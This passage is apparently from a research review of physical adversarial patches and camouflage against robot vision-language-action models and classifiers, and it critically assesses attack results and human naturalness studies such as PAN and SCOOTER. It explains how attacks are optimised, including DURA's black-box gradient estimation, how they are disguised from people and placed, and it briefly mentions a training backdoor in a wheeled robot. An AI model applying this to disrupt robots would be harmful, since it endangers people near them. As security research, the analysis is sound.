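Lu and colleagues call the last column "physical", but those runs also took place in the simulator, with the patch pasted into the camera image. The column measures how well a patch made with real footage works in simulation, whereas an attacker usually needs a patch made in simulation to work on a real robot. They explain the column's weaker results partly by the clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective in real footage. They also mention that a real robot smooths its movements and that its mechanics can absorb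 some wrong decisions. Smoothing may well protect real robots, but it can't explain results from a simulator. If a controller averages its last four commands, for example, one bad command has only a quarter of its usual effect, although four in a row have their full effect.

The researchers tested a real robot on three tasks that involved grasping, placing and manipulating objects, and repeated them three times. The robot failed every time a patch was present, wherever they put it. This is encouraging evidence for the attack, but the sample is small, and even nine failures in nine runs would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as about 72%. The researchers describe these trials as qualitative, and they report no runs with an ordinary printed pattern of the same size.

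Liu and colleagues recalculated Lu and colleagues' patch on FastWAM, a model that also learns to predict how a scene will change, and laid it on a simulated table under the object that the arm had to handle. They compared it with their own patch and with a random pattern, because any large, unfamiliar pattern can confuse a robot. Each condition had 400 runs.

| Model under attack | No patch | Random pattern | Lu and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' patch |
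|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, used to design the patches | 95.5% | 62.3% | 48.8% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 81.0% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 74.5% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 66.3% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 49.0% | 24.3% |

The random pattern alone lowered FastWAM's success rate by 33 points, compared with 47 for Lu and colleagues' method. For π0, the drops were 17 and 44 points. Researchers who run a physical trial without this control could therefore attribute failures to a patch's design when ordinary patterned paper might also cause them.

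The patch's position also mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues moved their patch from under the object to other parts of the table, π0's success rate rose from 24% to between 50% and 77%, and FastWAM's from 35% to between 76% and 85%. They had calculated the patch for places under objects, which probably made the difference larger. Their result conflicts with Lu and colleagues' impression that position made no difference, and is based on far more runs, though in simulation. Liu and colleagues also printed two patches and report that both disrupted a real robot, but their main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

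### Printed objects and real robot arms

*Tex3D* reports the largest set of physical trials. The researchers 3D-printed objects with adversarial colouring and had a Franka arm with a single camera try to pick them up and put them down, 100 times for each task. They repeated the tests with the objects in different positions. The arm failed in 67% to 68% of trials with the printed objects, 50% to 57% with flat patches optimised for varied views and lighting, and 41% to 51% with ordinary flat patches.

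In the simulator, the flat patches caused failure in 100% of trials under ideal conditions, but only 67% when the camera angle varied and 63% when the object turned. Much of their physical weakness may therefore come from geometry rather than printing, as Lee and colleagues' comparison of a bottle and a flat block also suggests. The textured objects were less affected, causing failure in 81% to 88% of simulated trials with varied positions and angles. The 67% failure rate alone doesn't measure harm, since the simulated arm also failed in 24% of trials with unaltered objects.

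Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm in the robot's view and left the object it had to handle unaltered. They designed the pattern by trial and error in a simulator, using only the robots' behaviour. The same ball had to work on two models, π0 and RDT, and on many tasks. They then 3D-printed the ball and tested both models on a real two-armed robot.

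The paper reports that 81.4% of the attack's effect transferred to the real robot for RDT and 82.2% for π0. Each percentage is the average, over five tasks, of

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{fall in success on the real robot}}{\text{fall in success in the simulator}}$$

In the roller-lifting task, RDT's success with the ball present fell by 32 percentage points on the real robot and 39 in the simulator, a transfer rate of 32/39, or 82%. The paper states at one point that success on the real robot "dropped by" 81.4% and 82.2%, but the actual falls were much smaller. This table gives averages for the five tasks, with the simulator in its easier setting (a tidy table and steady light).

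| | RDT, simulator | RDT, real robot | π0, simulator | π0, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the ball | 58.0% | 43.2% | 75.8% | 60.2% |
| Success with the ball | 26.6% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 28.4% |
| Fall, in percentage points | 31.4 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 31.8 |
| Share of normal successes lost | 54% | 59% | 51% | 53% |

The last row suggests that the ball was no less effective in the physical world. The real robot succeeded less often even without the ball, so the attack had fewer successes to prevent. This lowers the transfer rate and makes the attack look weaker.

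These results would be impressive if they were reliable, but Yang and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each task on the real robot, and they do not report a test with a plain ball, which might also have distracted the robot. The transfer rates are also remarkably similar, between 79% and 84% for all ten pairs of task and model. Even with 100 real runs per condition, chance alone would typically shift an individual rate by 15 percentage points or more. The paper does not explain why the rates are so close.

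In the simulated tests with the ball, success fell by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras could see the ball, but by only 14 to 19 points when one could. These ranges cover both models and both difficulty settings. A larger ball, with a radius of 5 cm, was less effective because it often extended beyond the edge of the picture as the arm moved.

### From robot arms to moving robots

All of these physical robot trials used arms that handled objects. In *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, Wang and colleagues observed that little research had examined attacks on navigating agents, and that changing viewpoints and complex surroundings had limited the early attacks. Written signs have misled a real wheeled robot, but there is no comparable result for a printed patch.

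The closest test used a digital attack on a real robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) calculated four patches that each pushed a robot's movements in one direction, and inserted them into the camera feed of a small wheeled robot. A patch had the intended effect 75% to 97% of the time, depending on how the robot's model generated its movements. By switching between patches, human operators steered the robot to every destination they chose. The same method worked 99% of the time on a simulated block-pushing task. Navigation models can therefore share the weakness that attackers exploit in models that control robot arms, which is plausible anyway because both often use the same kinds of image network.

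The paper lists its attack as physically realizable, but a printed version would face severe limits. The patches filled a quarter of the image and stayed in the same part of it as the robot moved. For a camera with a 90° field of view, a printed sheet 2 m away would have to be 2 m wide to fill that much of the image, and it would move across the image whenever the robot turned.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) comes closer to testing a patch on the floor. Its wheeled robot turned, stopped or drove straight on when a certain pattern appeared in the lower part of its camera image. But the attacker had tampered with the robot's training to make it respond to the pattern, whereas an ordinary patch has to work without such tampering.

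Distance is the main reason not to apply the results from robot arms directly to navigation. When Lu and colleagues varied the size of their patch, the arm succeeded in 80% of runs with the patch filling 3% of the image, 62% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 21% at 10%. With the example camera, a 25 cm patch fills 10% of the image from 40 cm away, 5% from 56 cm and 3% from 72 cm. These distances are normal on a table, but a wheeled robot usually sees a wall or a piece of furniture from several metres away. To fill 5% of the image from 3 m, a patch would have to be about 1.3 m wide. The comparison is rough, because models differ and the researchers pasted their patches into the image, but the required width grows in proportion to the distance.

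Grasping also requires more precision than navigation. A gripper that closes 3 cm to one side of a cup has failed, but a robot that stops 30 cm to one side of a chair may still have reached its goal. An arm working above a patch also often keeps it in view for the whole task, while a wheeled robot can drive past it. A patch would be most likely to work against a wheeled robot where the robot has to come close to it, such as at a narrow doorway or a charging station.

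## Attacks designed to look natural and their authors' own user studies

A patch large enough to mislead a robot from several metres away is also large enough for people to see, so an attacker who wants it to stay in place has to make it look ordinary. Researchers have tried to disguise patches in three main ways: fitting the pattern to an existing picture or style, having an image generator draw it, or making it resemble wear and damage. Some have asked people to judge the results, mostly in small studies of their own design.

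### Fitting the pattern to a picture or style

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the colours and textures of another. Their attack, AdvCam, looks for the altered image that minimises

$$L = (L_{\text{style}} + L_{\text{content}} + L_{\text{smooth}}) + \lambda L_{\text{attack}}$$

$L_{\text{style}}$ measures how much the altered area's textures differ from those of a reference picture, such as a photograph of stains. $L_{\text{content}}$ rises as the object loses its original appearance, and $L_{\text{smooth}}$ rises with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack stronger but the disguise worse.

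Duan and colleagues used the method to put adversarial stains on a stop sign and an adversarial logo on a T-shirt. In a digital example, they hid an adversarial pattern in posters on a wall, and a classifier labelled the minivan parked in front of the wall as a traffic light.

AdvCam is one of five attacks that Li and colleagues later applied to simulated cars and showed to a new group of viewers. The other four are:

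- *CAMOU* (2019) hides vehicles from detectors with a camouflage pattern. A neural network learns to imitate both the simulator that paints the car and the detector that looks for it, and the software then searches for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score. The pattern does not have to resemble anything.
- *MeshAdv* (2018) alters the shape or the surface colours of a 3D model so that pictures of it mislead a classifier or detector. It does not use a reference picture either.
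- UPC, from *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), designs one pattern for a whole category of objects, such as all cars. An optional constraint keeps the pattern close to an ordinary picture, for example of a bird.
- DAS, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, starts with a simple picture, such as a smiling face, painted on the car. It changes the colours to draw the model's attention away from the car, with an extra penalty for changes along the picture's outlines, because people recognise things largely by shape.

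A picture on a car can confuse a model even without adversarial changes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the classifier ResNet-152 recognised the unpainted car in 73.5% of images. This fell to 47.9% with a picture optimised only for appearance, and to 32.5% with the full attack, so more than half of the drop came from the picture itself. Two other classifiers, however, did slightly better with the non-adversarial picture than with no picture.

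### Drawing the pattern with an image generator

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff-NAT* that disguises weaken attacks because they leave fewer patterns to choose from. A method that has to stay close to one picture can try only small variations of it. An image generator offers more choice. The generator used here is a diffusion model, which learns from large collections of images to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Its output therefore usually looks like a picture of something. The attacker searches over the generator's inputs instead of changing pixels directly.

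Earlier methods of this kind fixed the patch's subject in advance, for instance a dog. Yan and colleagues also let the search change the subject, so a patch that starts as a dog can turn into another animal if that fools the detector better. Their patch reduced a person detector's average precision to 4.4%, compared with 9.7% for the best earlier disguised patch.

### DURA's natural-looking patches for robots

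Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used a diffusion model to attack vision-language-action (VLA) models. Their attack, DURA, designs a single patch to work across many scenes and instructions:

1. The software converts an ordinary picture into a compact list of numbers and partly covers it with noise.
2. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise.
3. The software turns the result back into a picture, pastes it into camera images from different tasks, and compares the robot's predicted movement with the one the attacker wants, such as standing still.
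4. It shifts the numbers to bring the two movements closer together, then returns to step 2 until the noise is gone.

Many such shifts could turn the picture into noise again. To prevent this, the software also runs the diffusion model on the same picture without any attack, and at each step it pulls the adversarial version part of the way back towards this clean one:

$$z_{t-1} = \text{Denoise}\big((1-\alpha)\,z_t + \alpha\, z_t^{\text{clean}}\big) - s\,g_t$$

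Here $z_t$ is the adversarial list of numbers with $t$ steps left, and $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ is its clean counterpart. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull, $g_t$ is the direction in which the attacker's loss rises fastest, and $s$ is the size of the shift.

A white-box attacker calculates $g_t$ by working backwards through the robot's model. A black-box attacker estimates it by adding random changes to the numbers and submitting the resulting pictures to the model. Suppose one change raises a number by 1 and gives a loss of 0.8, while another lowers it by 1 and gives a loss of 0.4. Compared with the average loss of 0.6, raising the number was worse by 0.2 and lowering it was better by 0.2. The estimate, leaving out a scaling factor, is

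$$\frac{(0.2)(+1) + (-0.2)(-1)}{2} = 0.2$$

so the software lowers the number.

The attacker does not need to know how the model works internally, but must be able to give it chosen pictures and see the exact movements it predicts. Han and colleagues allowed 204,800 queries per patch. In a separate test, allowing only a sixteenth as many queries reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 49%. Someone with a copy of the robot's model could run this search, but watching the robot at work would not be enough.

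The table shows the share of simulated tasks that robot arms failed, averaged over four groups of tasks. Han and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it includes failures that would have happened without the attack.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Earlier patch method adapted to black-box access | 42.3% | 31.3% |
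| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary picture alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 percentage points, which makes it a valuable control. The adapted black-box method did barely better than that picture. Lu and colleagues' universal patch, which had transferred poorly to π0, also had little effect on π0-FAST, with a failure rate of 26%. Against OpenVLA with white-box access, however, older methods that made no attempt to look natural already caused failure in nearly every trial, so DURA's main advantage there is its appearance.

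Failure is also easier to cause than a particular movement. On OpenVLA, the arm made the movement the attacker wanted in 82% of steps with the white-box patch and 67% with the black-box patch, compared with 25% without a patch. Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised pattern, not just the presence of a patch, caused the arm to freeze. Supporting that conclusion would require the same measurement with an ordinary picture, which they do not report.

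As with Lu and colleagues' results, the label "physical" can mislead. Han and colleagues report 79.3% success for black-box patches in a "physical" setting, meaning that they designed the patches on a model trained with recordings of real robots. They appear to have tested the patches in the simulator, since the failure rates without a patch are identical to those in the simulated setting.

They tested printed patches on a real arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. In the sequence they show, the arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it, and stopped again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused that arm to stop, but they don't report the number of trials, a success rate, or a result for an ordinary printed picture.

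Size may matter less for this attack than for earlier ones. In one group of simulated tasks, a white-box patch caused failure in 77% of trials when it filled 2% of the camera image and 99% when it filled 5%. For a camera with a 90° field of view, a patch 3 m away would have to be about 85 cm wide to fill 2%. People hang pictures of that size on their walls, so a natural-looking patch might suit an attack on a navigating robot better than a noisy patch would, though Han and colleagues tested only robot arms.

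The evidence that the patches look natural comes entirely from software. The researchers pasted eight patches from each method into ten simulated scenes and calculated six scores for the area around the patch. One score measures how far the image departs from the statistics of ordinary photographs, and another uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, to judge whether it looks more like a natural or a synthetic photo. Two compare the image with the same scene without a patch, one measures the colour jump at the patch's edge, and one measures the roughness of the pattern inside it. DURA came closest to the untouched scene overall.

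The three rival methods were not designed to look natural, so the comparison was an easy one. Some of the scores also measure something other than naturalness. A framed photograph of a cat can look natural on a table, but it would do badly on the comparison with the empty table because it changes the scene a great deal. A blank grey card would get a perfect score for smoothness whether or not it looked natural. Han and colleagues collected no human ratings, and neither did Chen and colleagues for their partly transparent patch.

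### Imitating damage

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvWT, an attack disguised as the cracks, rust, fading and dirt that people are used to seeing on road signs. The researchers trained an image-translation network on about 4,500 photographs of signs, half of them damaged, until it could add realistic damage to a clean sign. A list of numbers determines what the damage looks like. AdvWT starts with random damage and varies these numbers, keeping whichever version most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. If this doesn't fool the classifier, AdvWT allows larger variations. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its internals.

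AdvWT misled eight classifiers in an average of 91% of cases on one collection of signs and 93% on another. Damage designed for one classifier misled the others less often, in an average of 45% to 64% of cases on one collection and 28% to 41% on the other. The simulated damage resembles real damage closely enough to be useful in training. A classifier trained with it read 95.4% of real damaged signs correctly, compared with 90.1% for one trained without it.

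Thirty-two people, 17 of whom had a background in computer vision, rated ten groups of on-screen images from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Each group contained a real sign, a sign with damage added by AdvWT, and signs altered by two light-based attacks.

| Image | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| AdvWT, simulated damage | 3.66 | 1.26 |
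| AdvLaser, a laser beam across the sign | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| AdvShadow, a shadow on the sign | 1.66 | 1.03 |

AdvWT scored far higher for realism than the other two attacks and about half a point lower than real signs. Irshad and colleagues call AdvWT a close match to real signs, but their statistical test shows only that the four kinds of image differed and does not compare those two directly. They also do not say whether the real signs were damaged. If the signs were clean, part of the gap might reflect how people judge damaged signs in general, and genuinely damaged signs would have been a better comparison.

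The shadow attack's low score is surprising, since shadows fall on signs every day. Irshad and colleagues describe the attack's shadows as simpler in shape than real ones, which may explain the score.

To test AdvWT physically, the researchers printed complete pictures of damaged 50 km/h signs and photographed them indoors and outdoors. They show examples that fooled the classifier but give no success rate. The method does not yet provide a way to reproduce the damage on a real sign. It also assumes that an object is made of a single material, so it would not yet work for a chair with a metal frame and a fabric seat.

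### A digital patch that viewers could not find

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tried to make a patch that people would not notice at all. Their attack edits a square that covers 14% of a photograph. To choose its position, the software looks for the highest value of

$$G = \sum_{\text{pixels in the square}} \frac{J}{S}$$

where $J$ measures how much the classifier relies on a pixel and $S$ how easily people would notice a change there. $S$ is low in busy textures, so a patterned carpet can hide larger changes than a plain wall. The software then changes mainly the brightness of the pixels and leaves their basic colour alone, again with larger changes where people are less likely to see them.

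Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of images, each an original and an attacked copy. Half of the copies contained Dutta and Zhang's patch. The other half were made with MPGD, a standard pixel attack confined to a square, which could change each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each pair, participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither was adversarial. They picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of pairs with the new patch and 94.5% of pairs with MPGD.

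The 4.2% is below the 25% expected from random answers because participants usually chose "both clean". That option may have hidden some weak suspicions, especially since the obvious MPGD squares showed participants what an attack was supposed to look like. A test that made them choose between left and right would have been more sensitive. Even so, the participants were experts who knew they were looking for attacks, so the result is strong evidence that the digital patch is hard to see.

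The study provides little evidence about whether a physical attack would look natural. The patch blends in because the software calculated it from the exact pixels around it. In a room, the background behind an object shifts as the robot moves, so a printed square can match its surroundings from one position at most. A person standing nearby would see the edge of the paper and any printing errors. Viewers in the study also compared two copies of the same photograph, whereas someone who walks into a room has no untouched copy to compare it with.

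Dutta and Zhang also tried printed patches, without adapting the method for print, and these misled a classifier in 70% of cases on average. They did not ask people to look for the printed patches, so the 4.2% figure does not apply to those. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that physical use would need further work.

### The audit of 48 papers

Even small user studies like these were uncommon in Li and colleagues' survey of 48 attack papers. Of the 20 papers that claimed naturalness or stealth, only 5 tested the claim with people, and 11 offered no experiment to support it. Such claims became more common, rising from 7 of the 22 papers published before 2020 to 13 of the 26 from 2020 to 2022.

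The paper-by-paper list in Li and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness* shows a higher number with no evaluation, 14 of the 20 papers, including the one on UPC. Another relied on automatic scores, and the remaining five are those that used human tests. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference between 11 and 14, but on either count most of the claims went untested.

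Some of the classifications are debatable. The list counts Athalye and colleagues' paper on the 3D-printed turtle as claiming naturalness, although they acknowledged that some of their alterations were noticeable.

Of the five human tests, the one in *MeshAdv* did not measure naturalness. Participants only had to say what an object was, which people can often do even when it looks very strange. In the other four, people judged, scored, ranked or chose images, so the results have no common scale. According to the list, only one of the five studies compared adversarial patches with real images.

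### How a study's design can favour its authors' attack

| Attack | Viewers | Task | Unaltered images shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 130 | Call each image natural and realistic, or not | No |
| DAS | 106 | Score each image from 1 to 10 | No |
| Diff-NAT | 45 | Choose the four most natural of 16 patches | No |
| AdvWT | 32 | Rate each image from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| IAP | 28 | Find the attacked image in a pair | Yes |

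How natural an attack appears can depend on the task viewers are given. Duan and colleagues included a pixel attack, PGD, with the same limit of 16 out of 255 as Dutta and Zhang's MPGD. Viewers who saw one image at a time called it natural and realistic 77.3% of the time. Those who saw MPGD beside the original identified it 94.5% of the time. The two attacks are not identical, and MPGD's square outline probably made it easier to spot. But people can also accept an image as natural on its own and still see at once that it differs from another.

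Viewers called AdvCam's digital images natural 80.7% of the time, only slightly more often than PGD's, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Duan and colleagues reasonably concluded that AdvCam was as stealthy as a small pixel change. When they printed the attacks, PGD needed changes eight times as large to work in one scenario and failed completely in another, while AdvCam still worked. A comparison of printed attacks might therefore have favoured AdvCam much more, but they did not ask people to rate the printed versions.

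In Yan and colleagues' study, 45 participants each had to choose four of 16 patches, and 34 of them (75.6%) included the top patch. This shows that people preferred it to the other patches, but not that 75.6% of them found it natural, because they had to choose four even if every patch looked odd. Random choices would have given each patch about 25%. Six of the patches, including the top one, were the researchers' own, so they had six chances of having the winner. Their other five received only 27% to 38%.

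Wang and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10 but reported percentages: 60.4% for DAS, 43.4% for *MeshAdv*, 40.6% for UPC and 39.6% for *CAMOU*. Each percentage matches a whole number of people out of 106, which suggests that it is the share who gave at least a certain score. They do not state the cut-off, and a different one could have widened or narrowed the gaps.

The choice of attacks to compare against matters as much. *CAMOU* did not claim to look natural, so looking more natural than it proves little. The third method in Duan and colleagues' study was a brightly patterned patch that viewers called natural only 19% of the time, and it may have made the other images look more natural by comparison. Irshad and colleagues asked people about attacks that used a laser beam and a shadow, but not about AdvCam or an attack that used reflected light, although they included both in their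 side-by-side pictures. They had excluded AdvCam from the tests of attack strength because it requires a particular classifier and a reference picture for each sign, but that need not prevent people from rating how natural it looks.

A study that doesn't include an unaltered image can rank attacks but can't show how far the best one is from looking normal. The ranking may also differ between studies. When Li and colleagues, three of whom had helped to design DAS, showed the five vehicle attacks to new viewers, *MeshAdv* ranked as the most natural. They had retrained some of the attacks and used different pictures and camera positions, any of which could have changed the order.

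Participants' knowledge can bias the results in either direction. Experts who expect an attack will search an image more carefully than a passer-by would, but they may look for the noisy patterns they know from research papers and overlook a smooth patch or a scratch. None of the five studies tested people in a place they knew well. A resident might think a poster looks natural and still wonder who hung it in the hall.

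Researchers also choose which views of an attack participants see. Li and colleagues found that one attack can look more natural than another from most angles but less natural from a few, so a few selected pictures could support almost any ranking. They propose showing ten images of each attack from a fixed set of angles, and claiming an improvement only if the new attack's average is higher than every competing attack's and the difference is statistically significant. They acknowledge that this can't remove all bias, because a new kind of attack may look most natural from those angles.

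## Controlled studies in which people rate naturalness

Researchers' user studies of their own attacks can't be compared, because each used different viewers, images and questions. Li and colleagues showed a single group of people five attacks on cars, along with harmless cars, under the same conditions. In 2023 they released the images and ratings as the Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, the first such dataset for physical attacks.

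### The images and viewers in the PAN dataset

The images come from CARLA, a driving simulator, which let the researchers change one condition at a time. They gave the car seven different surfaces. Five were the attacks CAMOU, MeshAdv, AdvCam, UPC and DAS. The other two were harmless, a clean car and a car with an ordinary picture painted on it. For each surface they varied the background (a crossroads or a car park), the light (day or night), the distance (5, 8 or 10 m) and the camera angle:

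$$7 \text{ surfaces} \times 2 \text{ backgrounds} \times 2 \text{ light levels} \times 3 \text{ distances} \times 32 \text{ angles} = 2{,}688$$

This gives 384 images of each surface.

Each camera angle combines a pitch (how steeply the camera looks down) with a yaw (its direction around the car). The paper reports eight pitch angles and four yaw angles, whereas its supplement lists four pitch angles and eight yaw angles. Both give 32 combinations, but the supplement is more likely to be right. Its yaw angles circle the car in steps of 45°, and its pitch angles run from 22.5° to 90°, which seems to be directly overhead. At 90° a standard classifier failed to recognise even the clean cars, as one would expect if only their roofs were visible.

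The 126 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. They sat about 70 cm from a 16-inch screen in a dimly lit room. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The screen then went dark, and they pressed a key to rate the image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

The instructions make these ratings harder to interpret. According to the supplement, Li and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each picture was "natural and beautiful". A rusty car can look natural without being beautiful, and participants may rate an ugly pattern lower even if they don't suspect an attack. Participants also had to decide for themselves what each rating meant. In interviews, some said they had developed a vague standard for each level, and that two levels sometimes seemed equally suitable.

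### How certain an average rating is

The 126 participants each rated 320 images, giving 40,320 ratings, or 15 per image. The researchers then removed three people who had given the same score more than 80% of the time. In two further rounds, they discarded the ratings that agreed least with everyone else's, 6.54% in the first and 9.36% in the second. If each percentage applies to what was left after the previous step, an average of about 12 ratings per image remained. Li and colleagues state that every image kept at least 10.

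The last round of removals raised the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters that reaches 1 when they agree perfectly, from 0.22 to 0.34. Some of this increase was inevitable, because discarding the ratings that disagree most raises agreement even if those raters were paying attention. Individual viewers still disagreed a good deal about the same image.

PAN deals with this disagreement by averaging. An image's mean opinion score is the average of its ratings, and the standard error shows how much that average would typically vary between groups of viewers:

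$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual ratings and $n$ is the number of people. If $s$ is 1 point and ten people rate each image, the standard error is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, 0.62. An image with a score of 2.8 could then have a true average from about 2.2 to 3.4. The margin for the difference between two such images is about 0.9 points. Narrowing the margin for a single image to 0.2 would take 96 people.

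The spread of 1 point is an assumption. Researchers who use PAN can replace it with the actual spread, because the dataset includes the distribution of ratings for every image.

An attack's average score is much more reliable than the score of any one image because it draws on about 4,600 ratings. Each participant also saw about 46 images of each surface, so a harsh or generous rater affected the scores of all seven in much the same way.

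### How natural the five attacks looked

MeshAdv had the highest average rating of the five attacks, 2.77, compared with 3.93 for the unaltered cars. The gap of 1.16 points is more than a quarter of the scale's range and far too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that even attacks advertised as natural look far less natural than unaltered cars, at least in this simulator.

MeshAdv looked more natural even though it was the second-strongest of the five attacks. In the researchers' reproduction, a classifier recognised 77% of clean cars, but only 38% of those with MeshAdv, 36% with DAS, and 41% or 42% with each of the other three attacks. Stronger attacks generally looked less natural in PAN, but there were exceptions.

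*CNCA* (2024), which generates car camouflage from a text description, is another exception. It tested camouflage made under different limits on the adversarial changes, and people rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average rating from 4.79 to 3.54 but made the attack stronger, reducing a detector's average precision from 0.606 to 0.449. At a limit of 1.5, the rating fell to 1.46 and the attack was slightly weaker than at 0.5, with the detector's average precision at 0.481.

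A comparison with clean cars can't separate the effect of the adversarial changes from the effect of having any picture on the car. A comparison with the harmless painted cars would be more informative, especially for UPC, which used the same ten pictures. AdvCam and DAS used five pictures, while CAMOU and MeshAdv used none, so the ranking partly reflects which pictures people liked.

### How the view and the picture changed the ratings

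Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The camera angle also affected ratings, but whether the car was at a crossroads or in a car park made no detectable difference. By choosing favourable conditions, an attacker could raise the rating by up to 34.73%. An attack that normally scored 2.5 would then score at most about 3.4, still below the average clean car.

The most natural-looking angle is harder to identify. The paper gives it as a pitch of 0° and a yaw of 90°, but the supplement lists no pitch of 0°. If the paper has these two labels swapped, cars looked most natural from directly above. That angle would be useless to an attacker, because the classifier can't recognise even clean cars from there.

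Changing the picture had a smaller effect than changing the view. Of the pictures tested, the cat made cars look the most natural. It scored 8.09% higher than the bird for UPC, 6.01% higher than the cartoon character Pikachu for AdvCam, and 5.04% higher than the smiling face for DAS. On an attack that scored 2.5, these gains would be 0.1 to 0.2 points. Li and colleagues picked the cat after seeing the ratings, so the gains may be slightly exaggerated.

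To test whether the car itself affected people's preferences, the researchers ran another study with 28 people and the same ten pictures. Half of the participants saw all 45 possible pairs and chose the picture in each pair that would look more natural on a car. Their favourites were the cat, the dog and Pikachu. The other half chose the more natural picture without a car in mind, and preferred the flower, the bird and the cat. How natural a picture looks therefore depends on where it appears, so an attacker could not pick a suitable one by testing pictures in isolation.

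### Why the ranking changed with the view

Overall, UPC looked more natural than AdvCam, but AdvCam looked more natural at yaw angles of 135° and 180°, and at a distance of 10 m. These reversals were too large to be explained by chance, and the 10 m images make up a third of the dataset.

Reversals like this occur when a change of view affects two attacks differently. Suppose attack A scores 3.0 from the side and 2.2 from behind, while attack B scores 2.5 from both. A has the higher average, 2.6 to 2.5, but a study that shows only the rear would rank B first. A picture may look sensible on a door but break up across the bumper and rear window. A fine pattern can be hard to see from a distance, while a large cartoon face stays obvious. Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to such interactions in general but did not test which features were responsible.

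Photographing every attack from the same place keeps the viewing angle constant, but that angle may still favour one of them. *CNCA* partly avoided this problem by using the same series of camera positions for every camouflage. However, its participants gave each camouflage only one score, so the study could not show whether the ranking changed from one position to another.

The ten-image test that Li and colleagues recommend to other researchers combines two pitch angles with five yaw angles, always at 5 m, in daylight and at the crossroads. They conclude in the supplement that the distance need not vary, even though they report a reversal at 10 m in the main paper. Both pitch angles are steep (67.5° and 90°), so the test also leaves out the lower views that a pedestrian would be more likely to have.

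### SCOOTER's test of whether altered photographs pass as real

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell that someone had altered an image, whereas PAN measured how good the image looked. It studied digital attacks that don't limit the size of each pixel change, such as recolouring a wall or redrawing part of a photograph. Researchers who propose such attacks often claim that people won't notice them.

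Their online study took about 18 minutes and had three stages:

1. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test with five images, because many of the attacks change colours.
2. They read an explanation of common alterations and then had to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these examples with an ordinary photo editor, so as not to train people to spot any particular attack.
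3. They rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, in random order, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Another six images checked their attention, and anyone who failed two of these was excluded.

In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited provided usable data. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 the comprehension check and five the attention checks. Those who remained were probably more careful than an average passer-by, and they had just learned what to look for.

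### How SCOOTER tests for "no difference"

An ordinary significance test checks for evidence that two averages differ. If it finds none, the averages may be the same, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered photographs differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule this out.

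Suppose the average ratings differ by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of 0.30. The true difference could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.35. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, and the attack's designers might report that as success, but the attack would fail the equivalence test. With a margin of error of 0.06, the range would be −0.01 to 0.11, and the attack would pass.

*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) set out the researchers' first plan, which used a slider from −100 to +100 and at least ten ratings for each of 6,000 images. At 100 images per person, this required 600 people per attack, and a 15% allowance for poor answers raised the total to 690. The final design needs only 50 people per attack and costs about £215.

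The smaller number is sufficient because the final study judges an attack as a whole instead of each image. Fifty people give 2,500 ratings to real photographs and 2,500 to altered ones. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, close to what the study found, and if personal differences in strictness cancel out, the standard error of the difference is

$$1.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{2500} + \frac{1}{2500}} \approx 0.04$$

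That is precise enough to detect a difference of 0.2, but it is of little use for judging individual images, because some attacks produced so many altered photographs that each received only about one rating.

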